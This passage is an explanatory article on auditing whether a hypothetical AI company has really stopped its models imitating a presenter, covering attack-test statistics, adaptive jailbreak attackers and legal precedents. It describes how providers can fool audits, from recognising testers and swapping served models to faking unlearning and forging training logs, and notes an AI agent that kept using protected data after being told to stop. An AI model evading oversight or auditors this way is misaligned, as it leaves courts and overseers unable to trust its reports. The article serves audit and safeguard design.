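| Description | 75 | 4 | 3 |
| Translated | 231 | 0 | 1 |
| Role-play | 225 | 24 | 3 |
| Long conversation | 210 | 9 | 2 |
| Sample supplied | 270 | 246 | 4 |

The four hits for descriptions are no evidence against Ostrel, since requests for other presenters produced three. Chance alone would rarely produce the role-play result. If asking for Velling made no difference, each of the 27 role-play hits would be equally likely to come from a request for her or for another presenter, and 24 or more would come from requests for her only about once in 40,000 tests.

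The long conversations are harder to interpret. A split of nine to two or wider in her direction would happen by luck about once in 30 tests, and the tester has run six tests. The tester should hold more long conversations before accusing Ostrel.

When a user uploads a sample of Velling's voice, the altered speech model still copies it almost as well as the old one did. Ostrel's changes to the models haven't prevented this, and its filter evidently doesn't recognise her recordings.

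### What 300 clean attempts allow

Direct requests produced no imitations in 300 attempts, which sounds conclusive. But if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 attempts the bound is 1%, so even finding no imitations only just meets the court's limit. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

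| Attempts without an imitation | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that a user succeeds within 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

When some attempts have succeeded, the tester can estimate the effect of repetition directly. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, based on n trials with c successes:

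1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no success. For the role-play requests, n is 300 and c is 24, so a user who makes 20 such requests has about an 82% chance of getting an imitation. An 8% success rate in Ostrel's report could therefore look more tolerable than it is, since anyone could make 20 requests in an evening.

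A clean result is weaker evidence than 3/n suggests, partly because listeners miss some imitations. If they recognise only 80% of them, 300 clean attempts count as 240, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. Testing several classes also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. For all six 1% bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 480 clean attempts in each class.

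Ostrel could also choose which model to submit after seeing how several perform. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes developers who search through many models and disclose only the one that suits them. An auditor who later rebuilt that model from the same code and data would find nothing wrong. Suppose Ostrel makes ten altered versions, each of which imitates Velling in exactly 1% of attempts. Any one version has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without imitating him, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. If Ostrel runs the trials itself and reports only the best result, the bound is unreliable. Naming one version before an independent test prevents this.

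### Attackers who adapt

These bounds apply to requests like the ones the tester sent. A tester who draws 300 role-play requests from a large and varied collection learns how the model responds to requests in that collection, but little about how it responds to types of requests the collection leaves out.

An adaptive attacker changes each request based on the last refusal, so the requests aren't a random sample. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes Ostrel's model imitate Velling every time. A test with 300 random wordings has a 3% chance of including it. An attacker may need a week to find it, but once it is on a public forum, everyone who copies it succeeds. The average success rate over all wordings would still be tiny, so it would be no use to Velling. Similarly, one of the erased image models resisted every prompt attack but still produced Taylor Swift's face when the attack started from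 a picture.

The tester should therefore also hire skilled attackers, let them adapt freely within a fixed time, and report their results separately. The sample size is then the number of attackers, not the number of requests they send. If ten people work for forty hours each and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. As many as a quarter of similar attackers might still succeed in forty hours, and the test doesn't cover attackers who spend four hundred hours. Automated attacks are easier to repeat, but the results from one program apply only to that program's way of searching.

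### If the company recognises the tester

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's public Ad Library to check how well the company was tackling scam ads. Meta worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Its staff soon recorded four days in a row with no scam ads in the results, according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta denies that this was misleading and points out that it also removed the ads from its platforms. Even so, the search results were no longer a fair sample of what Meta's users saw.

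Ostrel could likewise respond well to the tester's requests without changing the service for its other customers. It wouldn't need to change many answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, considered a company whose software treats two groups of people differently. In an audit of 400 decisions, split evenly between the groups, the company could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

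One defence is to include check questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the public service. If the company falsifies m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k check questions exposes it is

1 − (1 − q m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. With 50 check questions and q at 0.8, the auditor has only an 18% chance of catching two false answers in 400, but an 87% chance of catching 20. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force the company to falsify more. It has to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones count.

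That protocol suits Velling's case less well, because Ostrel knows whom the order protects and can recognize a request that names her, even among thousands about other presenters. The tester has to conceal who is asking instead. The requests should come from ordinary paid accounts with no visible connection to the court, at the pace of a normal customer, and the order should permit this if Ostrel's terms of service don't. They should also look natural, since *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can detect specially constructed requests and send them to the model it claims to run.

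Ostrel's special treatment of the official testing account can itself become evidence. If role-play requests from ordinary accounts produce 24 imitations in 300 attempts, and the same requests from the testing account produce none, Ostrel would need to explain the difference. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues more generally for auditors knowing in advance what a likely set of answers looks like. Clips that customers saved before the audit would give the tester that knowledge.

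### A different model under the same name

A company can also run one model for the tester and another for some of its customers. Most evidence of undisclosed swaps concerns firms that resell access to other companies' models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three such firms through 24 connections, each sold as access to one named model. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers didn't warn the resellers about the audit, in case the resellers changed their services. The results are consistent with swapped models, but the researchers don't treat a failed check as proof of intent.

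Asking a model for its name is a poor test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several models a system instruction to say they were Llama, and the models generally did. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's prose also did no better than guessing at telling the model from a compressed copy of it.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, detects swaps from text alone, even if the provider sends only some requests to the substitute. It requires a copy of the model that the provider claims to run, and works like this:

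1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor's copy calculates how surprising it finds each token of the answer. The surprise s is minus the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. For each token, the copy also calculates the average surprise H and the variance σ² to expect if it had written the answer itself. The answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).
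4. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, until the scores balance around zero.
5. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, and compares the count with what honest settings produce.

If an answer's total surprise is 75, the expected total is 54 and the variances add up to 36, then z is (75 − 54) / √36 = 3.5, and the answer counts as suspicious.

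The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 honest services. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the other model was an earlier release of the claimed model. In one such setting, it never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time.

This failure is close to Velling's concern that Ostrel might still run the old model, which may differ from the altered one in little besides imitating her. *KBF* (2026) caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and rejected none of 16 genuine services, but it compares a reseller with the developer's official service, and here the developer is the suspect. A very sensitive test can also raise false alarms. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers offering the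 same model. They found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to compression and low-level software, so a difference alone doesn't show that Ostrel has cheated.

Requests to imitate Velling detect this swap better than general tests do. If Ostrel sends a random tenth of all requests to the old model, which imitates her in 81% of direct attempts, 300 direct requests will almost certainly expose the swap. If Ostrel instead assigns a tenth of its customers to the old model, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing the swap. With 30 unrelated accounts, that chance falls to about 4%.

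### Changes after the test

Ostrel may pass honestly in March and release an update in April. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that deliberately switches models after an audit. If the new model answers the auditor's old questions differently, the auditor can detect the switch by repeating them, so a careful company would keep those answers the same and change the rest. A tester rechecking Ostrel should therefore use new requests as well as old ones.

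Between full tests, software can cheaply monitor a model for signs of change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has altered the model, so the researchers compared averages from two periods. They then shuffled the records between the periods many times to see how often chance produced as large a difference. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at one 2025 model's prices.

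One study monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 likely changes, so a test result can go out of date quickly. Its method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services it could reach through one large gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change in the model noticeably changes how often each appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and adds up the evidence over time, with statistics that let the observer stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

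An alarm shows that something changed, but the change might be only new hardware. Ostrel's Velling filter sits outside the model, so an engineer could switch it off without changing the answer to "x" or setting off an alarm. The order should therefore require a new round of Velling requests after every alarm, and at regular intervals even if there is no alarm.

### Whether her work was in the training data

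*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability for one of Velling's columns suggests that the column was in the training data.

"Unusually low" requires a comparison. Suppose an auditor trains a number of similar models, half of them with the column and half without. The average loss on it is 2.1 for models that saw it and 2.3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. Ostrel's model has a loss of 2.15. If the losses follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the odds is

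[(2.15 − 2.3)² − (2.15 − 2.1)²] / (2 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.44

so the result is about 1.6 times as likely if Ostrel used the column, which is weak evidence. Combining all 900 columns could make it much stronger, but Ostrel would have to reveal the probabilities, and somebody would have to pay for the comparison models.

In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that membership inference tests on large language models barely beat guessing for most kinds of text. In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call membership inference a rough prediction, because training data and other data often resemble each other. For example, if Ostrel deleted Velling's original columns but missed a blog that quoted them, the model might still recognise the quotations.

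Even a perfect membership inference test would not settle whether Ostrel has stopped imitating her. A model can train on one of her columns among trillions of words and never learn to write like her. Kim and colleagues' retrained speech model, on the other hand, copied speakers whose recordings it was never trained on. Membership inference is useful if Ostrel has sworn that it removed her columns, or if the order forbids training on them. If the order forbids imitation, the test can at most suggest where an imitation came from.

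### Passing an unlearning check without unlearning

In many proposed checks on unlearning, a tester infers from a model's answers whether it has lost particular data. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) describes the usual reasoning that a model hasn't unlearned an item if it responds to the item as it does to its training data. The paper assumes that a provider knows which items a person wants removed, and that the provider may prefer to fool the check rather than remove them.

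Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two procedures that let a provider pass existing checks while keeping the information it claimed to have removed (*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*). They were pessimistic about whether verification can prevent this.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such a deception works on image classifiers, including one that recognises people's faces. They did not change the internal processing that had learned the data. For requests to forget a whole category or person, they altered only the final stage, which turns that processing into an answer. For requests to forget individual pictures, they substituted answers typical of pictures the model had never seen. Three checks based on outputs accepted the false claims about 97% of the time. On the face model, a check of whether the classifier still recognised the person accepted 99.6% of them.

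Generators are harder to fake in one respect, because a tester can ask for new columns or pictures, not just check known items. But Ostrel can produce the same mismatch between outputs and weights with an honest filter. A weaker signal also doesn't necessarily mean the data is gone. Xue and colleagues note that a provider can make privacy tests less effective by adding noise during training or restricting what its outputs reveal, whether or not the model has unlearned anything.

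Velling could plant a marker, such as an invented phrase that she repeats in her columns, and later check whether the model still responds to it. Researchers have proposed more elaborate versions for image classifiers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that after approximate unlearning, models lose artificial markers considerably faster than genuine data, so the model could stop responding to the phrase and still imitate her style.

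### One success against many failures

If an order forbids imitation altogether, one clear example proves a breach, even if thousands of other attempts failed. The tester doesn't need to know how the model works. Ostrel will dispute whether the example is genuine, so the tester should record the whole session, keep the original file, and repeat the request from another account in front of a witness. The panel and the controls are still necessary, because one listener hearing Velling in a single clip could be a coincidence.

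Showing a breach takes more evidence if the order tolerates a small rate of imitation. At a rate of exactly 1%, Ostrel's model would produce three imitations in 300 attempts on average, and six or more about 8% of the time. So the tester would need at least seven to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds the limit. Velling may reasonably ask for a stricter rule for direct requests, under which any confirmed imitation is a breach.

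Failed attempts can't prove removal. A model with a good filter, a model that has unlearned Velling and a model that never saw her work may all refuse the same 10,000 requests. More failed attempts lower the bound on the success rate for those kinds of request, but they don't reveal which of the three models is being tested. *Adversarial Multiplicity* argues that, for audits in general, sending inputs and observing outputs doesn't reveal whether a developer has edited the weights.

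A careful tester would therefore certify something narrow, such as "Between 3 and 28 March, we sent 480 requests in each of six classes from 30 customer accounts and found no recognisable imitation of Ms Velling. If our listeners missed none, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests succeeded during that period." The tester has no evidence that the model no longer contains her voice, though Ostrel's lawyers may want the statement to say so.

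## Audits with access to weights, training records and logs

An outside tester can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to imitate Velling from one that merely refuses to. An auditor with access to Ostrel's systems has a better chance. The auditor can use the weights to test directly what the model has kept, the training records to see how Ostrel made it, and the logs to see what Ostrel's customers have received.

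### Testing the weights

With a copy of the weights, the auditor can run the model without Ostrel's filters or system instructions. If the bare model writes a recognisable Velling column on a plain request, Ostrel has only suppressed the imitation. The auditor can also search the files the product loads for an adapter or a stored voice that nobody deleted, and test the compressed versions as well as the full model.

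A bare model that fails to imitate her may still hold most of what it learned, as the relearning experiments with facts showed. The auditor can measure this with a relearning test:

1. Train copies of the altered model briefly on 5, 20 and 200 of Velling's columns.
2. Do the same, with the same settings, to a comparison model that never had her work.
3. Ask every copy for columns on subjects that the training columns don't cover.
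4. Have regular readers judge the results in a blind recognition test.

These are invented results:

| Velling columns used in training | Altered model: readers name Velling | Comparison model: readers name Velling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 61% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 200 | 68% | 60% |

Neither model appears to imitate her before the training. But the altered model imitates her as well after training on five columns as the comparison model does after two hundred, so it must have kept much of what it had learned from her.

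Xue and colleagues describe a simpler version that counts how many passes through the forgotten data a model needs before its loss on that data falls below a threshold. Loss is a poor measure of style because a model can lower it by memorising the columns. A better test would be to have readers judge new columns written by the model.

Few companies would train a second large model just for comparison. A cheaper substitute is to test the altered model on several columnists who began publishing after Ostrel collected its training data. The model was not trained on their work, so the number of columns it needs to imitate them is a fair estimate of the number it would need to imitate Velling if it retained nothing of hers.

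The auditor should also train a copy of the model on material unrelated to Velling, such as recipes. If her style comes back, the recipes can't have taught it. Slow recovery is weaker evidence than fast recovery because it shows only that these training settings didn't revive the imitation quickly, so the auditor should try several settings and repeat each run.

The test is less useful for voices, because a speech model that clones voices from short clips can copy Velling's without further training. It still makes sense if the model can produce her voice from her name alone.

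An auditor who resumes training on the supposedly forgotten material should check whether the imitation returns, rather than rely on the size of the weight updates. In principle, a model that already knows the material should need only small updates. Zhou and colleagues tested TruVRF, a method based on this idea, on image classifiers whose provider had only pretended to unlearn a category, and it caught about 16% of the fakes. The provider had changed only the final stage of the classifier, but that stage affects the size of the updates.

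### Representation Unlearning Verification

In November 2026 Zhou and colleagues proposed a check of their own, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). It compares the hidden states of the original model with those of the altered one. The auditor needs both models, running in software that exposes the hidden states, along with the forgotten material, similar material that the provider kept, and a set of reference items. The weights and training logs can stay private. For each item, RUV measures four kinds of change:

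- which parts of the network respond most strongly to the item
- how far the direction of its hidden state has moved
- which reference items have the most similar hidden states
- how closely the item still fits in with others of its kind

Suppose four of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same before and after unlearning. The two lists of neighbours contain 16 different items, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25, and the third measure is 0.75.

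Any update to a model moves its hidden states a little, so RUV subtracts the average change in the kept material from the average change in the forgotten material. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "kept" many times to see what gaps arise by chance. If G is the real gap, and the shuffled gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

Z = (G − μ) / σ

For example, if hidden states moved by 0.30 for the forgotten items and 0.12 for the others, G is 0.18. With μ at 0 and σ at 0.03, Z is 6. RUV calculates Z for all four measures and uses the second highest, so one odd result can't decide the verdict. If the scores are 6, 4.1, 1.2 and 0.7, the verdict depends on whether 4.1 exceeds a cut-off taken from the shuffled data.

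RUV was correct on 98.9% of genuine requests to forget a whole category or person and 94.9% of requests to forget individual pictures. It rejected at least 99.5% of the fakes, nearly all of which had passed the output-based checks. It took about four seconds on a small classifier.

RUV was much less strict about partial removal, accepting the result 84% of the time when the provider had removed only three-quarters of the pictures in a category. If the same rate held in Velling's case, Ostrel could leave 225 of her 900 columns in the training data and probably pass.

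All these tests used image classifiers, one of which recognised faces, and Zhou and colleagues leave generators to future work. Ostrel's language model also has hidden states, so an auditor could compute the same measures. But to forget Velling, the model would have to lose a way of writing that other columnists partly share, rather than a label as a classifier does, and nobody has shown what pattern of changes to expect in that case.

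A change in hidden states also doesn't prove a loss of ability. The unlearning method RMU scrambles hidden states by design, so it would probably do well on RUV. But a little unrelated fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had hidden. For now, RUV's most plausible use in a case like Velling's is to expose a company that claims to have unlearned someone when it has only added a filter.

### Checking how Ostrel made the model

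If Ostrel retrained its model, the auditor can search the list of training data for Velling's columns, copies of them, and clips that the old model generated. The auditor must then establish that Ostrel trained on that list and that customers are using the resulting model.

Signed model versions help an auditor check which model customers are using. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the string. If Ostrel signs and dates the hash of every version, it can't quietly replace the file it gave the auditor. It could still run another file on its servers, so the auditor should send the same requests to the public service and the audited copy, and compare the answers.

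To check the list, the auditor can repeat parts of the training. Xue and colleagues describe a log that records the weights, the data and the update rule at each step. The auditor recomputes a step and checks that

‖w_t − g_t(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ ε

where w_t is the recorded weights after step t, g_t is the update rule, d_t is the batch of data and ε is the permitted error. No batch may contain anything from the forget set.

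A full log, with a copy of the weights from every step, would take up about 140 million gigabytes. Ostrel's training run has a million steps if each step uses 15 million tokens, and one copy of its 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Saving only every thousandth copy would reduce the total to about 140,000 gigabytes. The auditor could then replay a few of the thousand stretches between saved copies, at roughly $9,000 each.

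Even so, Xue and colleagues warn that a model's owner can forge the log by swapping data points. A typical Velling column has about 1,100 tokens, less than 0.01% of a batch, so replacing it with someone else's column would barely change the training step. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so unless Ostrel has made its training exactly repeatable, the tolerance ε must be above zero, and a false entry could fit within it.

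Cryptographic proofs are meant to close this gap. Xue and colleagues describe a system in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The provider also produces a short proof that it did the computation correctly, which an auditor can check without repeating the computation. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the data. Researchers have demonstrated the system on simple regression models and neural networks, but that doesn't show that it would work on a model with 70 billion weights. In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) rate such proofs as the strongest evidence available but among the most computationally demanding, and say that they scale badly with model size.

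Using secure hardware to verify unlearning takes less computation. A protected area of a chip runs the unlearning program and issues a signed report that the right program was loaded. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of these areas have too little memory for large models, and that the report doesn't guarantee that the program finished without interference.

Both approaches check only the procedure. Even if Ostrel proved that it trained the model without 900 listed columns, the model might still have learned from a blog that quoted them.

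Velling could also plant markers in her work. A model can lose an added marker but keep the work around it, so Wang and colleagues hide a "seed" inside a person's genuine data and have the provider train the model to learn each item whole, including the seed. The person then trains a small program to look for the seed in the model's outputs. A larger seed is easier to detect but also easier for the provider to notice.

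*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives the secrets to a *verification authority*. The authority trains an adapter that is the product of three matrices, B, C and A. B and A are the same for everyone, while each choice of C, called a passport, makes the model forget a particular target. Before release, the authority splits C in two and merges the halves into B and A.

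Suppose the matrices B, C and A are single numbers, with B = 2, C = 3 and A = 5, so the adapter's total effect is 30. The authority splits C into 1.5 × 2 and releases 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 2 × 5 = 10. An outsider sees 3 and 10, which many combinations could produce. The authority knows B and A, so it can calculate (3 × 10) / (2 × 5) = 3, which matches C, and confirm that the provider used the right passport. With real matrices, it uses an approximate form of division and allows a small error.

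On two standard image datasets, classifiers with the right passport got every picture in the forgotten category wrong, and got 97% of the other pictures right on one dataset and 88% on the other. Nobody has tried the method on a generator, and Hendrix and colleagues tested it on no more than 100 targets. The passport also controls only the adapter. If the model could already write like Velling using its main weights alone, the authority could certify the adapter without removing that ability.

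None of these methods can start on the day the court makes its order:

| Evidence | What someone must arrange beforehand | Whom the court has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed training run | Ostrel saves the order of the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights | Ostrel, unless an outsider kept the log during training |
| Cryptographic proof | Ostrel fixes its data list by hash and adapts its training program | Whoever listed Velling's material |
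| Secure hardware | Ostrel runs the work inside the protected chip | The chip's maker |
| Hidden seeds | Velling marks her work before Ostrel collects it, and Ostrel adapts its training | Ostrel, to train honestly even if it later cheats on unlearning |
| TrustErase | The authority lists everyone who might need removing | The authority |

Velling published her columns long before the dispute, and Ostrel could hardly have listed every presenter who might one day sue, so the useful records in her case are the ones Ostrel happened to keep. A court could order Ostrel to keep better records for its next model, with an outsider holding the signed hashes from the first day of training.

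### Counting imitations in the logs

All the tests so far depend on requests an auditor thought of, but logs contain the requests customers made and the answers they got.

This difference mattered when music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that its model Claude reproduced their song lyrics. In March 2025 the court dismissed their claim that Anthropic had contributed to infringement by its users, because the publishers alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics. The publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written some of the example prompts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. The court allowed them to amend the claim. Velling might face a similar objection if her own tester had prompted every imitation in evidence.

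Searching logs takes some care. Suppose again that Ostrel produces 2 million spoken clips a day and 200 imitate Velling. A random sample of 3,000 clips has only a 26% chance of including even one. The auditor should instead run a voice matcher over everything. With the loose cut-off from the earlier example, the matcher flags 190 imitations and about 2,000 other clips. If listeners check 400 of those 2,190 clips and recognise Velling in 35, the estimate is

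2,190 × (35 / 400) / 0.95 ≈ 202 imitations a day

The 0.95 corrects for the 5% of imitations that the matcher misses. The auditor can measure that miss rate by adding known imitations to the search. The matcher must also differ from the one in Ostrel's filter, since any clip that reached a customer has already passed that one.

Producing this estimate intrudes on strangers' privacy. About 365 of the 400 clips are unrelated to Velling, and some may be private messages from people who rely on Ostrel to speak for them. Text logs are worse, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation between news organisations and OpenAI ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case.

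Velling's auditor can work with far less access. The matcher can run on Ostrel's servers, and the listeners need to hear only a sample of flagged clips, without account names. The order can forbid using the clips for any other purpose and set a deadline for deleting them.

Companies also have a legal reason not to monitor how their models are used. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the court let the music publishers' amended claim proceed in October 2025, partly because Anthropic's filters allowed it to analyse users' prompts and Claude's outputs, which supported the allegation that it knew about the infringement. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had collected this data while developing the filters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. A lawyer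 might conclude that a company is safer keeping no logs, so Velling's order should require Ostrel to keep them for a fixed period.

### Who could carry out the audit

Concord's case also produced a template for supervising a filter. Anthropic and the publishers agreed on terms, which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its existing "guardrails" and apply consistent ones to new models and products. Anthropic may change them if that doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness. While the case lasts, the publishers can report in writing that lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating that it won't. The publishers can then go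 back to the court, which can enforce the agreement.

This procedure is quick and cheap, and it would suit Velling's voice filter. But the agreement sets no permitted failure rate and appoints no auditor, so the publishers have to find failures themselves. It is hard to tell whether a change has "materially" reduced effectiveness without measurements from before and after the change.

Accepting a filter early can also weaken the case for anything stronger. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics. Loeb & Loeb report that she found the proposed ban too broad and poorly defined, because it covered an enormous catalogue, including songs the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic could not easily have worked out what to avoid. She also found that the agreement on filters already addressed the reputational harm from Claude's outputs. Any remaining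 harm was a matter for money damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*. Velling can at least supply a list of her columns, but she should say in any filter agreement that she still wants the model changed.

The US Federal Trade Commission has made several companies destroy models. Its settlement with Everalbum required the company to confirm its deletions in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The commission then required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 to destroy models built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete customers' photographs and the face-recognition models derived from them.

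A sworn statement gives an executive a personal reason to check, but it proves only that someone was willing to swear to it. The approach suits an adapter that Ostrel trained only on Velling, or her stored voice file, because an auditor can determine whether a particular file is gone. Destroying Ostrel's general model because of one part in 15 million of its training text would be hard to justify.

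In 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California showed little patience with a company's own account of its compliance. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, had sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, and obtained a temporary restraining order barring them from using Capconvert's information or any AI agent they had developed, trained or prompted with it. Tushnet (2026), in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*, reports that the court then issued a preliminary injunction in May.

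Brown admitted that his agents had gone on using the information. He said he had told the agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, and that what remained was a background process. On 28 July the judge found that he had violated the restraining order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The order forbade him to use such agents at all, so his distinction between their actions and his own "rings hollow". Being "merely a lay person" did not help him either, since nothing suggested that he had asked an expert whether his method would work. The judge also ordered the defendants to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices.

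The case concerned trade secrets, and Brown had conceded the most important facts. Still, a letter from Ostrel's lawyers saying that the company "has complied" would be in a similar position if no engineer had tested the claim. The wording of the restraining order is also useful because it covered tools that the defendants had trained or prompted with the protected material, as well as the outputs.

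A court could appoint an independent expert to examine Ostrel's systems. The expert would need deep access, for which there is now a precedent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

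Even narrow redactions can remove the most useful parts of an audit report. When METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had also agreed to the arrangement voluntarily. Velling would need a right of access that Ostrel couldn't withdraw, and a judge who could read the redacted passages.

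### The company's objections

Ostrel will say that its weights and data lists are trade secrets, but courts regularly handle such material, for instance by letting experts read source code on an isolated computer under a confidentiality order. Velling doesn't need to see the files, and the auditor can publish success rates and relearning curves without revealing how the model works.

The objection about security is stronger, because every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. A relearning test also produces new models that imitate Velling very well, and the auditor must destroy them afterwards. Running the audit on Ostrel's machines is safest, but then Ostrel controls the equipment. Zhou and colleagues assume that the software reports hidden states faithfully and that the company really deploys the model it submits. A dishonest company could violate both assumptions, so the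 auditor should bring the testing software, check the hash of the weights, and compare some of the answers with those of the public service.

Running the bare model and fine-tuning it on a few hundred columns is cheap compared with the roughly $9 million that Ostrel would spend on retraining, though paying readers and listeners adds to the cost. Proofs for a model of that size may not be feasible. A court can begin with the cheap tests and order a search of the training records only if the results or Ostrel's claims make it necessary. The logs and an outside test may be enough if Ostrel promises only that customers won't hear Velling's voice, but it should expect to give auditors access to the weights if it tells the court that it has removed her from the model.

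### Testing each new release

These results apply only to the version the auditor examined. Ostrel may fine-tune the model again, compress it for phones or replace it, and each change can bring the imitation back in a different way.

The auditor can match the amount of testing to the size of the change. After a filter update, the auditor repeats the outside tests with fresh requests. After fine-tuning or compression, the auditor also tests the bare model and runs the relearning test. An entirely new model also needs a search of its training data, including anything older models generated. It needs new tests with samples of Velling's work too, because a better model may copy her prose from three columns when its predecessor could not.

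The agreement in Concord's case already extends to future models, but the publishers' right to a written reply lasts only as long as the lawsuit. Velling's order should stay in force after her lawsuit ends. It could require Ostrel, for perhaps five years, to send the auditor the hash and test results of each version before release. It could also allow Velling to request an extra audit whenever she finds a convincing imitation.
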